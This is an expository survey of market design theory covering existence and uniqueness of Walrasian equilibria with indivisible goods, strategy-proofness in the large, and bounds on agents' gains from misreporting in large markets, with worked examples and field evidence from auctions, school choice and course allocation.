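Suppose there is one unit each of two goods. Charlie values the pair at 1 and a single good at 0. Sonia values either good at 0.75 and gains nothing more from having both. Giving Charlie both goods is efficient, since Sonia would get at most 0.75 from them.

No prices support this allocation. Charlie buys the pair only if the two prices add up to at most 1. At least one good then costs 0.50 or less, so Sonia wants to buy it. Since every Walrasian equilibrium is efficient, this economy has none. Theorists usually rule out such cases by assuming gross substitutes, which Charlie's preferences violate.

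Now replace the pair with a continuum in which half the buyers are like Charlie and half are like Sonia, with half a unit of each good per buyer. At a price of 0.50 per good, the market clears:

- Every Sonia buys one good and doesn't care which. Half of them take the first good and half take the second, which uses up half the supply of each.
- Every Charlie is indifferent between buying the pair and buying nothing. Half of them buy it, which uses up the rest.

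The average gain per pair of one Charlie and one Sonia is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, up from 1 when there was only one of each. A single Charlie has to buy both goods or neither, but when there are many Charlies, some can buy both and the rest neither, in whatever proportion clears the market. Azevedo and colleagues trace this idea to Michael Farrell, who argued in 1959 that irregularities in individual demand matter less as the number of consumers grows.

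### Existence, and a gap in its proof

Their Theorem 1 generalises the example by showing that every economy of this kind has an equilibrium, whatever the distribution of preferences, and that all its equilibria are efficient. If η has full support, meaning that every neighbourhood of types has positive probability, the equilibrium price vector is unique.

To prove that market-clearing prices exist, Azevedo and colleagues used a rule that raises each good's price by its excess demand. Prices clear the market exactly when this rule leaves them unchanged, and a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees such prices if aggregate demand is well behaved. One step of the proof relied on the claim that every sequence of allocations has a convergent subsequence. Yokote (2026), in *Constrained optimal transport with an application to large markets with indivisible goods*, showed that this claim is false.

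In Yokote's counterexample, two goods are perfect substitutes and cost the same, so every buyer is indifferent between them. Each allocation in a sequence ranks the buyers by how much they value a good, divides the ranking into equal segments (2, then 4, then 8, and so on), and gives neighbouring segments different goods. Any two of these allocations differ for half the buyers, so no subsequence converges, although total demand for each good never changes.

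The theorem survives, because Yokote also found another way to prove existence. Let V_t(p) be the most that type t can gain at prices p, and define the potential

L(p) = ∫ V_t(p) dη(t) + p·q.

The slope of L with respect to a good's price is the good's supply minus the quantity that buyers demand. Supply and demand are equal at a minimum of L, so a price vector clears the market exactly when it minimises L. L is convex, and a designer can find its minimum by repeatedly raising the prices of goods in excess demand and lowering the others, even if buyers regard some goods as complements.

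Yokote assumed that all types lie in a closed and bounded set, which rules out full support in the 2013 model, where the set of types is unbounded. Replacing V_t(p) with V_t(p) − V_t(0) removes this restriction. Since each buyer takes at most one unit of each good, the absolute value of this difference is at most the sum of the absolute prices, so the integral is finite for any distribution. The potential still grows without limit as prices rise or fall without limit, so it has a minimum.

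### Buyers who are almost indifferent

Hosoya (2022), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of the Equilibrium Price in Quasi-Linear Economies*, proved that the normalised equilibrium price is unique if every consumer has quasilinear utility. With indivisible goods, the price may not be unique, because demand can stay the same over a range of prices, as in the continuum version of Watt's example.

Full support rules this out because some buyers are always close to changing their minds. Let W*(q) be the largest total value that the supply q can yield, and let p be any equilibrium price vector at that supply. The proof compares p with what a little more of good g would add to W*.

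1. Increase the supply of good g by a small amount δ, and consider an efficient allocation of the larger supply. At prices p, no buyer prefers her bundle in the new allocation to the one she had. Adding up over all buyers shows that W* rises by at most p_g·δ.
2. Choose any ε > 0. By full support, a positive mass of buyers do not buy good g but would value adding it to their bundles at more than p_g − ε. If δ is small enough, one can give all of the extra supply to them, so W* rises by at least (p_g − ε)·δ.
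3. Since ε can be as small as we like, the rate at which W* rises is exactly p_g.
4. Taking away a small amount of good g from buyers who value it only slightly above its price lowers W* at the same rate.

The slope of W* in the direction of good g is therefore p_g. W* depends only on preferences and supply and has only one slope in each direction at q, so there can be only one equilibrium price vector.

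Proposition 1 follows from this argument and assumes full support. W* is then concave and continuously differentiable, and its gradient is the equilibrium price vector P*(q). P* varies continuously with supply, and the price of each good falls as its own supply rises. For example, with one good and values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, W*(q) = q − q²/2 and the price is 1 − q. In the continuum version of Watt's example, W*(q) equals q up to a supply of one unit per buyer and stays at 1 beyond that. At one unit per buyer, the slope of W* drops from 1 to 0 and every price between 0 and 1 clears the market.

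Full support is sufficient but not necessary for a unique price. The economy of Charlies and Sonias has only two types, yet its only equilibrium price is 0.50 per good. The Charlies split between buying and not buying only if the two prices add up to 1, and the Sonias split between the goods only if the prices are equal.

### From a unique price to small gains from lying

Proposition 1 concerns changes in supply, whereas a lie changes the distribution of reported preferences. Roberts and Postlewaite needed prices to be continuous in that distribution as well. A unique price at the limit economy is enough for this if market-clearing prices stay within bounds and limits of equilibria are themselves equilibria. *Upper Hemi-Continuity of the Equilibrium-Set Correspondence for Pure Exchange Economies* (Mertens and Hildenbrand, 1972) studies the second condition.

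Suppose a sequence of economies converges to a limit whose only market-clearing price vector is p*, and let pₙ clear the n-th economy. If the pₙ did not converge to p*, infinitely many of them would stay at least some fixed distance from it. Since prices are bounded, a subsequence of these would converge to another vector, which would also clear the limit economy. But p* is the only vector that does, so the pₙ converge to p*. All market-clearing prices of nearby economies therefore lie close to p*, as continuity requires at an economy with a single market-clearing price vector.

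In the quasilinear model, we can use Yokote's potential instead of assuming the two conditions. If we measure surplus relative to zero prices, a change in one buyer's report among n changes the potential at any prices p by at most (|p₁| + … + |p_G|)/n. The potentials with and without the lie therefore converge to the same limit as the market grows. If that limit has a single minimizer, the minimizers of both potentials converge to it because the potentials are convex.

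The shape of the potential also shows why Watt's buyer has so much influence. In her economy the limit potential is max(1 − p, 0) + p, which equals 1 at every price between 0 and 1, so a tiny tilt moves the minimum from one end of this interval to the other. If values are instead uniform and there is enough supply for half the buyers, the potential is (1 − p)²/2 + p/2. This curves upwards on both sides of its minimum at 1/2, so a small tilt moves the minimum only slightly.

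If a lie changes the prices from p to p′, it gains a buyer at most

V_t(p′) − V_t(p) ≤ |p′₁ − p₁| + … + |p′_G − p_G|,

because a fall of 0.01 in one price saves her at most 0.01. When types are independent draws from a full-support distribution, the distribution of reports converges to η with probability one, and the largest possible gain from lying converges to zero. This holds even if the liar sees everybody else's report. It is not a worst-case guarantee, since a few unlucky draws may still look like Watt's economy, but such draws become rare as the market grows.

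### When no prices clear a finite market

One difficulty in applying this to real markets is that a finite economy may have no equilibrium, in which case the Walrasian mechanism is undefined. In a supplement to their article, Azevedo and colleagues proved that the equilibrium prices of the continuum economy approximately clear the market in large finite replicas, and clear it exactly in infinitely many of them.

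In the example of Charlie and Sonia, if there are two Charlies, two Sonias and two units of each good, the market clears at a price of 0.50. Each Sonia takes a different good, and one Charlie buys the remaining pair. The same is true for any even number of copies.

With an odd number of copies, no prices clear the market. If every Sonia bought a good, an odd number of goods would remain, and one of them would be useless to the Charlies. Leaving one Sonia with nothing and serving one more Charlie is more efficient, because it loses 0.75 in value and gains 1. But a Sonia goes without a good only if both prices are at least 0.75, and at those prices no Charlie would buy the pair.

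The failure matters less as the number of copies grows. With 101 copies and prices of 0.50, 50 Charlies buy both goods, 51 Sonias buy the first good and 50 buy the second. Everybody gets a bundle she likes best at these prices, but one of the 202 units stays unsold. The total value is 125.75 out of a possible 126.

A similar bound holds for any finite economy if the designer uses the prices that minimise the potential. By the Shapley–Folkman theorem, a result about sums of non-convex sets, the designer can give every buyer one of their best bundles at these prices, and total demand will differ from supply by at most G units of each good, however many buyers there are. Holding back G units of each good is thus enough to prevent shortages. As long as every buyer gets one of their best bundles, a buyer can gain from lying only by changing the prices, so the argument above still applies.

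*A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets* (Milgrom and Watt, 2025) avoids shortages in another way, by charging consumers a fixed percentage more than producers receive. Equilibria with such a markup exist in quasilinear markets even if preferences are not convex, and consumers never demand more than is available.

The supplement's replicas do not have full support, because copying a finite economy never adds a new type. Approximate clearing therefore doesn't by itself ensure good incentives. The earlier market with n identical buyers and n identical sellers clears exactly at every size, but some trader can always gain at least about 1/2 by lying.

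### Full support without a rate

Full support requires some buyers near every price, but it doesn't specify how many. Suppose 10,000 buyers each want one unit of a good, there are 5,000 units, and the price is the midpoint of the range of market-clearing prices. Suppose also that the buyers' values are not random but are the evenly spaced quantiles of a distribution on [0, 1].

If the distribution is uniform, neighbouring values are 0.0001 apart, and removing one unit of supply raises the price from 0.5 to 0.5001. If the density is 4|v − 1/2|, every interval still has positive probability, but the density falls to zero at exactly the price where the market clears. The two lowest values among the buyers who get a unit are then 0.505 and about 0.5087, and the highest value among the other buyers is 0.495. Removing one unit raises the price from 0.5 to about 0.507, about seventy times the increase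 in the uniform case.

The gain from lying grows in the same way. Any buyer who gets a unit can report a value barely above the highest losing value, which lowers the price to that level, and she still gets the unit. She saves about 0.00005 under the uniform density and 0.005 under the other density.

Flatter densities make the price respond still more strongly. The table shows how far the price rises when one unit of supply disappears, again with half the buyers served:

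| Buyers | Uniform density | Density proportional to the distance from 1/2 | Density proportional to the ninth power of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0007 | 0.13 |

All three distributions have full support on [0, 1], and in all three the effect vanishes as n grows. It falls as 1/n in the uniform case, as 1/√n for the density 4|v − 1/2|, and as only n^(−1/10) in the last column. A higher power of |v − 1/2| in the density would make the decline slower still, so full support alone does not guarantee a rate that holds for every distribution. Later work obtained rates by assuming a minimum slope of demand.

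Evenly spaced values put the market-clearing price where buyers are scarcest. If 10,000 values are drawn independently from the density 4|v − 1/2|, the price usually lands about 0.05 away from 1/2, where more buyers have similar values. The gap between the lowest winning value and the highest losing value then averages about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for evenly spaced values. A buyer who knows only the distribution therefore expects to have much less influence than one who sees all the reports and finds the price at 1/2. The average gap is still about nine times as large as in the uniform case.

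### What a designer can learn from reports

A designer can't confirm full support by looking at reports. Suppose half of all values lie between 0 and 0.4 and the other half between 0.6 and 1, and there are enough units for half the buyers. If exactly half the buyers have high values, every price between about 0.4 and 0.6 clears the market. A buyer can then lie to lower the price from about 0.5 to about 0.4, no matter how many other buyers there are.

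If 1 per cent of the buyers are instead spread evenly over the gap, the distribution has full support on [0, 1], the limit price is unique, and the gain from lying goes to zero. But a hundred independent reports would include nobody from the gap about 37 per cent of the time. If only one buyer in a million had a value in the gap, 10,000 reports would include none of them 99 per cent of the time. For any finite number of reports, a full-support distribution can be practically impossible to distinguish from one with a gap.

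The problem is worse with several goods. With ten goods, a type consists of 1,023 values. Even if we record only whether each value is high or low, there are about 10^308 combinations, so no market could contain a buyer near every type.

The proof of uniqueness uses only a small part of the condition. It requires that, for each good, some buyers would add the good to their bundles if its price fell slightly and others would give it up if its price rose slightly. A designer can count such buyers if the reports are honest. In the example with 10,000 evenly spaced values, 100 buyers have values between 0.50 and 0.51 under the uniform density, but only 2 do under the density 4|v − 1/2|. The designer cannot establish full support from either count, but could infer from the count of 2 that a single report can move the price much further than expected in a market of that size.

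## Strategy-proofness in the large, 2011–2019

Full support makes large gains from lying rare in a large market, but some sets of reports may still allow them. In a paper first drafted in October 2011 and published in 2019, Azevedo and Budish argued that a designer need not rule them out. Their criterion, strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L), requires only that an agent have almost nothing to gain by lying if she knows no more than the distribution of the others' reports. They recommend it for markets in which exact strategy-proofness would exclude too many good mechanisms.

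### Honesty for price takers

The definition of strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L) applies to mechanisms that work for any number of agents n, with a fixed, finite set of types. The mechanism must be anonymous, so that what an agent receives depends only on her own report and on how many agents send each report. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. The mechanism is SP-L if, for every full-support distribution m and every ε > 0, there is an n₀ such that, with more than n₀ agents, no agent can expect to gain more than ε by lying when the others' reports are independent draws from m.

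Strategy-proofness in the large is weaker than strategy-proofness because it requires only that honesty be nearly optimal in large markets, on average over the others' reports. The condition covers every full-support distribution of those reports, so an agent in a large enough market has little reason to lie even if she is wrong about the others' preferences or expects some of them to lie.

Azevedo and Budish present SP-L as a generalisation of price taking. When reports are random and the market is large, one agent barely affects the distribution of the aggregate of reports, or of anything the mechanism computes from it. An auction computes a price, and a school-choice system may compute the chance of getting into each school. If an agent would want to lie even while taking these quantities as given, the mechanism is "manipulable in the large".

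Auctions of government bonds illustrate the difference. In a uniform-price auction all winners pay the market-clearing price, and in a pay-as-bid auction each winner pays her own bid. Suppose a bidder values a bond at $100 and expects the price to be $60 whatever she bids. Under uniform pricing she can safely bid $100. If she has to pay her bid, she will prefer to bid $61, which saves her $39 per bond no matter how large the market is. Milton Friedman argued for uniform pricing on similar grounds in 1960 and again in 1991.

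### Two units at $100

The uniform-price auction also shows why Azevedo and Budish average over the others' reports. Each bidder reports how many units she wants and the most she would pay for each. The price is the highest at which demand is at least as large as supply, or zero if demand falls short at every positive price. Suppose supply is two units per bidder, and everybody else asks for two units at $100 each. The remaining bidder also values each of two units at $100.

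- If she is honest, demand equals supply and the price is $100, so she gains nothing.
- If she asks for only one unit, demand is one unit short of supply at every positive price. The price drops to zero and she gains $100.

She could do even better by bidding $1 for two units, because she would then get both at $1 each and gain $198. Either lie gains her as much with ten million bidders as with ten, so the auction is not ex post approximately strategy-proof.

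To profit from such a lie, she has to know that demand and supply match so closely that her own bid decides the price. If she knows only that the others' reports are independent draws from a full-support distribution, the probability that her bid decides the price goes to zero as the market grows, so the uniform-price auction is SP-L.

This argument does not require full support. In another of Azevedo and Budish's examples, every other bidder asks for four units, at either $100 or $25 each with equal probability, and there are again two units per bidder. The price is $100 if at least half of the bidders offer $100, and $25 otherwise. A bidder who values four units at $100 each can gain by bidding $26, but only if her bid decides the price. With 1,000 bidders, the probability of this is about 2.5 per cent and her expected gain is about $7.50. With a million bidders, her expected gain is about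 24 cents.

Uncertainty about the others' bids doesn't remove the incentive to misreport if the price doesn't depend on which of the possible bids they make. If the others all want two units and offer either $100 or $200, demand at $100 equals supply however many of them offer $200. A bidder who values the units at $100 can still push the price from $100 to zero by asking for only one unit. Azevedo and Budish consider such precise beliefs unrealistic and assume full support to exclude them.

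The $100 example does not contradict the theorem that Roberts and Postlewaite proved for replica economies, although a larger auction of this kind is a replica of a smaller one. They compared the result of a lie with the equilibrium that is best for the liar when everybody is honest. In this example, every price from 0 to $100 clears the market when everybody is honest, so the liar's best equilibrium has a price of zero and gives her $200. Neither lie gives her more than $198, so by their definition she gains nothing. She gains in the auction because its rule selects the highest market-clearing price, and her lie replaces that price with a much lower one.

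If the supply were one unit smaller, $100 would be the only market-clearing price, and their theorem would not cover the auction, just as it does not cover Watt's economy. She could then bid $1 for two units and get the one unit that the others leave, gaining $99 even by their definition.

### Splitting the gain from a lie

Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 1 states that every envy-free mechanism is SP-L. Hammond had found the corresponding result for a continuum of agents, where one report cannot change the aggregate. The proof for finite markets has to separate two effects of a lie, because a single report can change the aggregate there.

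Let μ be the distribution of all n reports, including the agent's own, and let Φ(t, μ) be what an agent who reports t receives at μ. Let Pr(μ | t) be the probability of μ if she reports t and the others' reports are independent draws from m. Her expected gain from reporting t′ instead of her true type t is

Σ Pr(μ | t)·[uₜ(Φ(t′, μ)) − uₜ(Φ(t, μ))] + Σ [Pr(μ | t′) − Pr(μ | t)]·uₜ(Φ(t′, μ)),

where both sums run over all possible μ. The first sum is what she would gain by receiving the bundle of an agent who reports t′ while the aggregate stays the same. This is her envy of such agents, so in an envy-free mechanism it cannot be positive. (At some μ nobody reports t′, and there is nobody to envy, but the probability of this falls exponentially as n grows.)

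The second sum is her gain from shifting the aggregate. Azevedo and Budish (2018), in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”*, bound it as follows.

1. The formula for multinomial probabilities gives Pr(μ | t′)/Pr(μ | t) = [μ(t′)/m(t′)] / [μ(t)/m(t)], where μ(t) is the share of agents who report t and m(t) is the expected share.
2. In a large sample the actual shares are typically within about 1/√n of the expected ones, so this ratio is within about 1/√n of 1.
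3. Her report therefore changes the probabilities of the different aggregates by a total of order 1/√n. Since utility lies between 0 and 1, her gain from these changes is at most of the same order.

With two equally likely types, the second sum is at most about 0.08 with 100 agents and 0.008 with 10,000. In general, Theorem 1 gives a bound of C·n^(−1/2+δ) for any δ > 0, where C depends on m and δ.

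The proof makes no assumption about how the outcome responds to the aggregate. Prices may jump, as long as one agent is unlikely to cause the jump. Since a Walrasian mechanism is envy-free in net trades, Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”*, conclude that it is SP-L, whichever equilibrium it selects, provided that it ignores agents' names and gives agents of the same type the same bundle. Unlike Roberts and Postlewaite, they need no continuity condition on prices. (Later authors obtained faster rates for Walrasian mechanisms by restricting the slope of demand.)

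SP-L therefore permits some strange rules. The earlier rule that forbids all trade when the average reported weight on good x exceeds 1/2 is envy-free, since nobody envies anyone when there is no trade. With finitely many types the rule is SP-L, although a trader who knew that the average was just above 1/2 could gain a lot by lying.

### Mechanisms that break ties by lottery

Some useful mechanisms create envy only through a lottery. In random serial dictatorship, also called random priority, an agent can envy only agents who chose before her. Azevedo and Budish call such mechanisms envy-free but for tie-breaking and prove that they are also SP-L, with a bound of order n^(−1/4+δ).

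The slower rate comes from the first sum, which can now be positive. The proof bounds this sum by dividing the lottery numbers into K equal intervals. An agent of type t likes her own bundle at least as much as that of any type-t′ agent in a lower interval. If both types' numbers are spread evenly over the intervals, the average envy of one type towards the other is therefore at most 3/K.

"Evenly" here means that each interval's share of the type's agents is within 1/K² of 1/K. Among N agents of a type, chance deviations in these shares are of order 1/√N, so K can grow only about as fast as N^(1/4). The resulting guarantee is weak. With 10,000 agents of each type, K is at most about 10 and the bound on envy is about 0.3, on a scale where the highest possible utility is 1. The true gain from lying can be much smaller, and it is zero in random serial dictatorship, which is exactly strategy-proof.

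### Which mechanisms are SP-L

Azevedo and Budish used Theorem 1 to classify mechanisms that are not strategy-proof:

| Market | Manipulable in the large | SP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions of many identical units | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price |
| One object per person, such as a school place | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial, Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudomarket |
| Several objects per person, such as courses | Bidding points auction, Harvard draft | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes |
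| Two-sided matching, such as doctors and hospitals | Priority matching | Deferred acceptance |
| Exchange | – | Walrasian mechanism, double auctions |

Of the mechanisms in the last column, only probabilistic serial meets the ex post standard, which Qingmin Liu and Marek Pycia call asymptotic strategy-proofness in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*. In probabilistic serial, agents simultaneously "eat" probability shares of their favourite remaining objects.

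The Boston mechanism, a school-choice system, fails even the weaker test. It fills each school with students who ranked it first before admitting anyone else. Suppose schools A and B each have places for a sixth of the students, two thirds of students prefer A, and one third prefer B. If everyone is honest, a student who ranks A first has a 1/4 chance of getting in, and one who ranks B first has a 1/2 chance. Both schools fill up in the first round, so ranking a school second gives no chance of a place. A student who values A at 1 and B at 0.8 therefore has an expected value of 0.25 if she ranks the schools honestly and 0.4 if she ranks B first. She needs to know only how popular the schools are to make this choice, and her gain does not shrink as the market grows.

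SP-L is of little use for judging voting rules, because every anonymous voting rule is envy-free and therefore SP-L. Even a rule that elects the least popular candidate qualifies, as does Jackson and Kremer's rule that builds a project when most people oppose it. Azevedo and Budish therefore define a strict version, which also requires every type to have some lie that would make her clearly worse off in the limit under some distribution. SP-L does restrict public goods mechanisms in which payments depend on individual reports. With quasilinear utility, such a mechanism is SP-L only if all types expect to pay the same amount in the limit. The Lindahl mechanism, in which people pay what they report, therefore fails, as it did under Roberts's criterion.

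### Evidence from auctions, schools and courses

Azevedo and Budish reviewed field studies to see whether their classification predicts which mechanisms cause trouble in practice. The evidence on bond auctions fits it well. Ali Hortaçsu and David McAdams found considerable bid shading in Turkish pay-as-bid auctions, while studies by Jakub Kastl and by Hortaçsu and co-authors found negligible shading in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders. The theorem can't explain negligible shading in such a small market, since 1/√13 is about 0.28, so it must have other causes as well. Uniform pricing also seems to have attracted more bidders when the US Treasury adopted it in the 1990s. Friedman had predicted this because amateurs would no longer need to outguess professional dealers.

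A 2006 study by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and co-authors found that some Boston parents manipulated the school-choice mechanism skilfully by putting a relatively unpopular school high on their lists. Others wasted their top ranks on popular schools that their children could not get into, and in extreme cases the child got none of the schools on the list.

Harvard Business School allocates courses by a draft, in which students take turns choosing and the order reverses after every round. The supplementary appendix gives an example with four courses, A to D, each with places for two thirds of the students, who take two courses each. A third of the students report the order A, B, C, D, another third B, A, C, D, and the rest A, C, D, B. Course A fills up in the first round and course B at about the end of the second. A student whose true order is B, A, C, D gets B and C if she reports it truthfully,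 but gets A and B, her two favourites, if she asks for A first.

Budish and Estelle Cantillon compared the preferences that Harvard students submitted with their true preferences, taken from survey data. The students misreported, and welfare was lower than it would have been had they been honest. It was also lower than if they had misreported optimally, so predictions that assume equilibrium play would have understated the loss.

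Other business schools let students bid for courses with points. Suppose a student has 900 points, likes three courses equally, and expects each to require a bid of 600. She gets no course if she honestly divides her points equally, but she gets one if she bids everything on it. Budish found that some students under such a system got none of the courses they bid for.

The Wharton School replaced its manipulable mechanism with Course Match, which is based on approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Each student gets a slightly different, randomly set budget of artificial money, and the mechanism buys her the best schedule she can afford at the clearing prices. The training manual advised the school's 1,600 students against strategic reporting because "You cannot influence the clearing price". The administration had worried about manipulation under the old system but did not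 mind that the new one was only SP-L. This shows that a school was willing to adopt the standard, but it does not show how honestly students then reported their preferences.

The case for SP-L over strategy-proofness depends mainly on the good record of mechanisms that are SP-L but not strategy-proof, since the mechanisms that caused trouble have neither property. Azevedo and Budish call this record incomplete. Alvin Roth found that labour-market clearing houses based on priority matching tended to fail while those based on deferred acceptance survived. He attributed the difference to stability, meaning that no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance is both stable and SP-L, so it is hard to tell which property explains its success. People also misreport in strategy-proof mechanisms, as Alex Rees-Jones found among US medical graduates, partly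 because they misunderstand the rules.

### Theorem 2 and the proxy mechanism

A designer might still prefer a manipulable mechanism if its equilibria were good enough. Some economists have defended the Boston mechanism because it has equilibria in which students are better off than under deferred acceptance. But in a large market, an SP-L mechanism can produce approximately the same outcomes as the equilibria of a manipulable mechanism, if a continuity condition holds (Theorem 2).

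The proof constructs a new mechanism that chooses agents' actions in the original mechanism for them. Let σ*(t, m) be the equilibrium strategy of type t in the original mechanism when everyone believes that types are independent draws from m. The new mechanism asks agents to report their types, computes the distribution μ of those reports, and submits the action σ*(t, μ) to the original mechanism for each agent who reported t.

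A simplified Boston mechanism with a single round shows how this works. Each student applies to one of two schools, A and B, which again have places for a sixth of the students each. Two thirds of students value A at 1 and B at 0.8, and the rest value B at 1 and A at 0.1. In equilibrium, one in six of the students who prefer A applies to B instead. The chances of admission are then 0.3 at A and 0.375 at B, so a student who prefers A has an expected value of 0.3 from either application. The proxy mechanism computes these chances from the reported preferences and applies to B on behalf of a random one in six of the students who prefer A. None of them could gain by claiming to prefer B. If equal numbers reported preferring each school, the mechanism would apply to every student's first choice.

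The usual direct mechanism for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium also plays on the agents' behalf, but it uses a distribution the designer assumed in advance. If this distribution is wrong, or if many agents lie, truthful reporting may no longer be optimal. The proxy mechanism avoids this problem by playing the equilibrium for the distribution of reports it receives.

Two steps complete the proof. First, the law of large numbers makes μ close to the distribution the reports are drawn from, so by continuity the proxy mechanism gives each agent nearly what she would get in the original equilibrium. Second, the argument behind the revelation principle applies approximately, so an agent gains almost nothing by lying to the proxy mechanism.

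Continuity means that in large markets a small change in beliefs and the distribution of types causes only a small change in outcomes. Azevedo and Budish concede that this is a substantial restriction. Auctions can violate it, because a slight change in the bids may cause a jump in the price or in the number of units a bidder wins. In a 2016 draft they replaced it with a weaker condition that allows isolated jumps. At a distribution where the original outcome jumps, the new mechanism gives agents a mixture of the outcomes at nearby distributions. They also found rules that violate even the weaker condition and that their construction fails to approximate. It is not known whether some other SP-L mechanism could approximate these rules.

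Even where the theorem applies, a school district might hesitate to use the proxy mechanism. Parents would have to report how strongly they prefer one school to another, which is harder than ranking schools, and many would find the calculation hard to follow. The benefit over deferred acceptance may also be small, and empirical researchers disagree about its size.

### Unknown distributions and infinitely many types

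Under the definition of SP-L, the required market size n₀ can depend on the distribution of reports, which the designer usually does not know. Rare types are the main difficulty because one more report of a rare type changes its share by a large proportion. With two types and 10,000 agents, the bound on the gain from shifting the aggregate is 0.008 if both types are equally common. It rises to 0.04 if one type makes up 1 per cent of reports, and to 0.37 if it makes up one report in 10,000. No single market size is large enough for every full-support distribution. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that convergence rates rarely settle whether a given number of participants, such as 1,000, is enough.

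*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) shows how to use a sample of agents' types to estimate the expected gain from lying, without knowing the distribution of types. Its guarantees hold for any number of agents. The sample must consist of true types, however, and past reports to a manipulable mechanism may not reveal them.

The independence assumption can be weakened to let an agent be unsure which distribution the others' reports come from, for example because she does not know whether demand will be high or low this year. If she considers finitely many full-support distributions possible, an SP-L mechanism gives her little reason to lie once the market is large enough for each of them. The reports must still be independent once the distribution is known, so this argument doesn't cover bidders who coordinate their bids.

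The restriction to finitely many types matters most in matching, where the number of possible rankings grows with the number of partners. Later authors relaxed the restriction for markets with artificial money. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) proves that competitive equilibrium from equal incomes is SP-L when buyers' values can be any numbers in an interval. The proof shows that one buyer's influence on prices shrinks as the market grows, and that prices stay above a positive minimum. Without that minimum, a buyer with a fixed budget could gain a great deal from a small change in a price close to zero. *Scalable Fair Division for 'At Most One' Preferences* (2019) obtains similar results in a low-rank setting, where a few underlying features determine buyers' values for many items. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) treats groups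 of buyers differently and still obtains the n^(−1/2+δ) rate.

### Stronger guarantees since 2014

SP-L limits each agent's expected gain from lying, but many agents may still gain a little. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object that SP-L does not ensure that honesty is exactly optimal for any positive fraction of agents, and that a few lies could change the outcome substantially. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) had addressed part of this problem for the assignment of objects by identifying a set of utility functions for which honesty is exactly optimal.

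Nguyen and colleagues propose uniform strategy-proofness, which requires the probability that no agent can gain by lying to be close to 1 in a large market. The probability comes only from the mechanism's own random choices, so this is a worst-case guarantee, like those of the privacy-based mechanisms.

Their mechanism for allocating bundles achieves this by rounding. It counts the agents who report each type, rounds each count up to the next point on a randomly placed grid, and computes prices from the rounded counts. A lie lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, which changes the rounded counts only if one of the two is next to a grid point. If there are ten types, each reported by at least one agent, and the grid points are 1,000 apart, the probability that any agent could change the rounded counts is at most 2 per cent. When no agent can change them, nobody can affect the prices,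 and honesty is exactly optimal for everyone.

Rounding adds imaginary agents, about 500 per type on average in this example. The 5,000 extra agents would distort prices badly in a market of 10,000 but hardly at all in a market of a million. A finer grid would make prices more accurate but raise the probability that somebody could gain by lying.

*Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* instead gives a stronger guarantee that holds only when reports are close to what the designer expects. Its mechanism assumes a particular large economy, with given proportions of each type and given supplies per person. If the actual proportions and supplies are close enough to these and the market is large, no agent can gain more than ε by lying, even if she knows everyone else's report. When types are independent draws from the assumed distribution, the probability that the actual proportions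 differ from the assumed ones by more than η is at most 1/(nη²). For η = 0.05, this bound is 4 per cent with 10,000 agents and 0.04 per cent with a million. If the designer has assumed the wrong distribution, the guarantee may never apply, whereas an SP-L mechanism's guarantee must hold for every full-support distribution.

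## The slope of demand and explicit rates since 2020

Under full support, the gain from lying vanishes at an unknown rate, and the general bound for SP-L falls only as about 1/√n. Watt found a faster rate for the Walrasian mechanism by assuming that demand responds to every price change at some minimum rate. This assumption generalises the density condition from double auctions to markets with many goods. Under it, one report can change prices by at most order 1/N, where N is the number of buyers.

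### A minimum response to prices

In Watt's basic model, N buyers with quasilinear utility and concave values compete for a fixed supply s. A buyer's demand is strongly monotone if there is a number m > 0 such that

(d′ − d)·(p − p′) ≥ m‖p − p′‖²

for any prices p and p′ at which she buys something, where d and d′ are bundles she demands at those prices and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. With one good, this means that her demand falls by at least m units for each unit increase in the price. With m = 0, the inequality is the law of demand, which every quasilinear buyer satisfies. In Watt's flat-demand example, no positive m works, because the other buyers' demand is the same at every price between 0 and 1.

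With several goods, demand has to respond to price changes in every direction. Suppose buyers want left and right shoes only in pairs. If left shoes become a dollar more expensive and right shoes a dollar cheaper, nobody's demand changes, so demand is not strongly monotone. When supplies of both are equal, the market determines the price of a pair but not how that price is split between the two shoes. One extra right shoe would reduce the price of right shoes to zero, no matter how many buyers there were.

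### A lie as a change in supply

The proof that strong monotonicity limits price impact is short. Suppose for simplicity that the market clears exactly for every good.

1. Buyer i lies, the market clears at prices p′, and she receives a bundle x. The others therefore demand s − x at p′.
2. If she had been honest, total demand at p′ would have been s − x + Dᵢ(p′). So p′ would clear the honest market if supply were s + δ, where δ = Dᵢ(p′) − x. This change in supply is no larger than the difference between two bundles that one buyer could consume, whatever the size of the market.
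3. Let p be the prices that clear the honest market at the actual supply s. Adding up the inequality above over all N buyers gives δ·(p − p′) ≥ mN‖p − p′‖².
4. The left side is at most ‖δ‖·‖p − p′‖, and therefore

‖p − p′‖ ≤ ‖δ‖/(mN).

Here N counts only buyers who buy something at both price vectors. Since a lie can help only by changing the prices, the gain is also at most of order 1/N, even if the liar knows everybody else's report. The same argument works with sellers whose supply responds to prices at a minimum rate.

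For example, suppose each buyer values x units at x − x²/2, so that she demands 1 − p units at price p and m = 1. If nobody can consume more than one unit and there are 50 buyers, a buyer who lies can move the price by at most 0.02 and gain at most 0.02. Roberts and Postlewaite's theorem does not provide such numerical bounds.

The actual gain in this example is much smaller. If there is half a unit per buyer, the best lie gains 1/(8(N² − 1)), or about 0.00005 with 50 buyers. To lower the price, the liar has to buy less than she wants, which offsets much of the benefit. A buyer who wants exactly one unit, however, can understate her value and still get the unit, so her gain can be as large as the whole change in the price.

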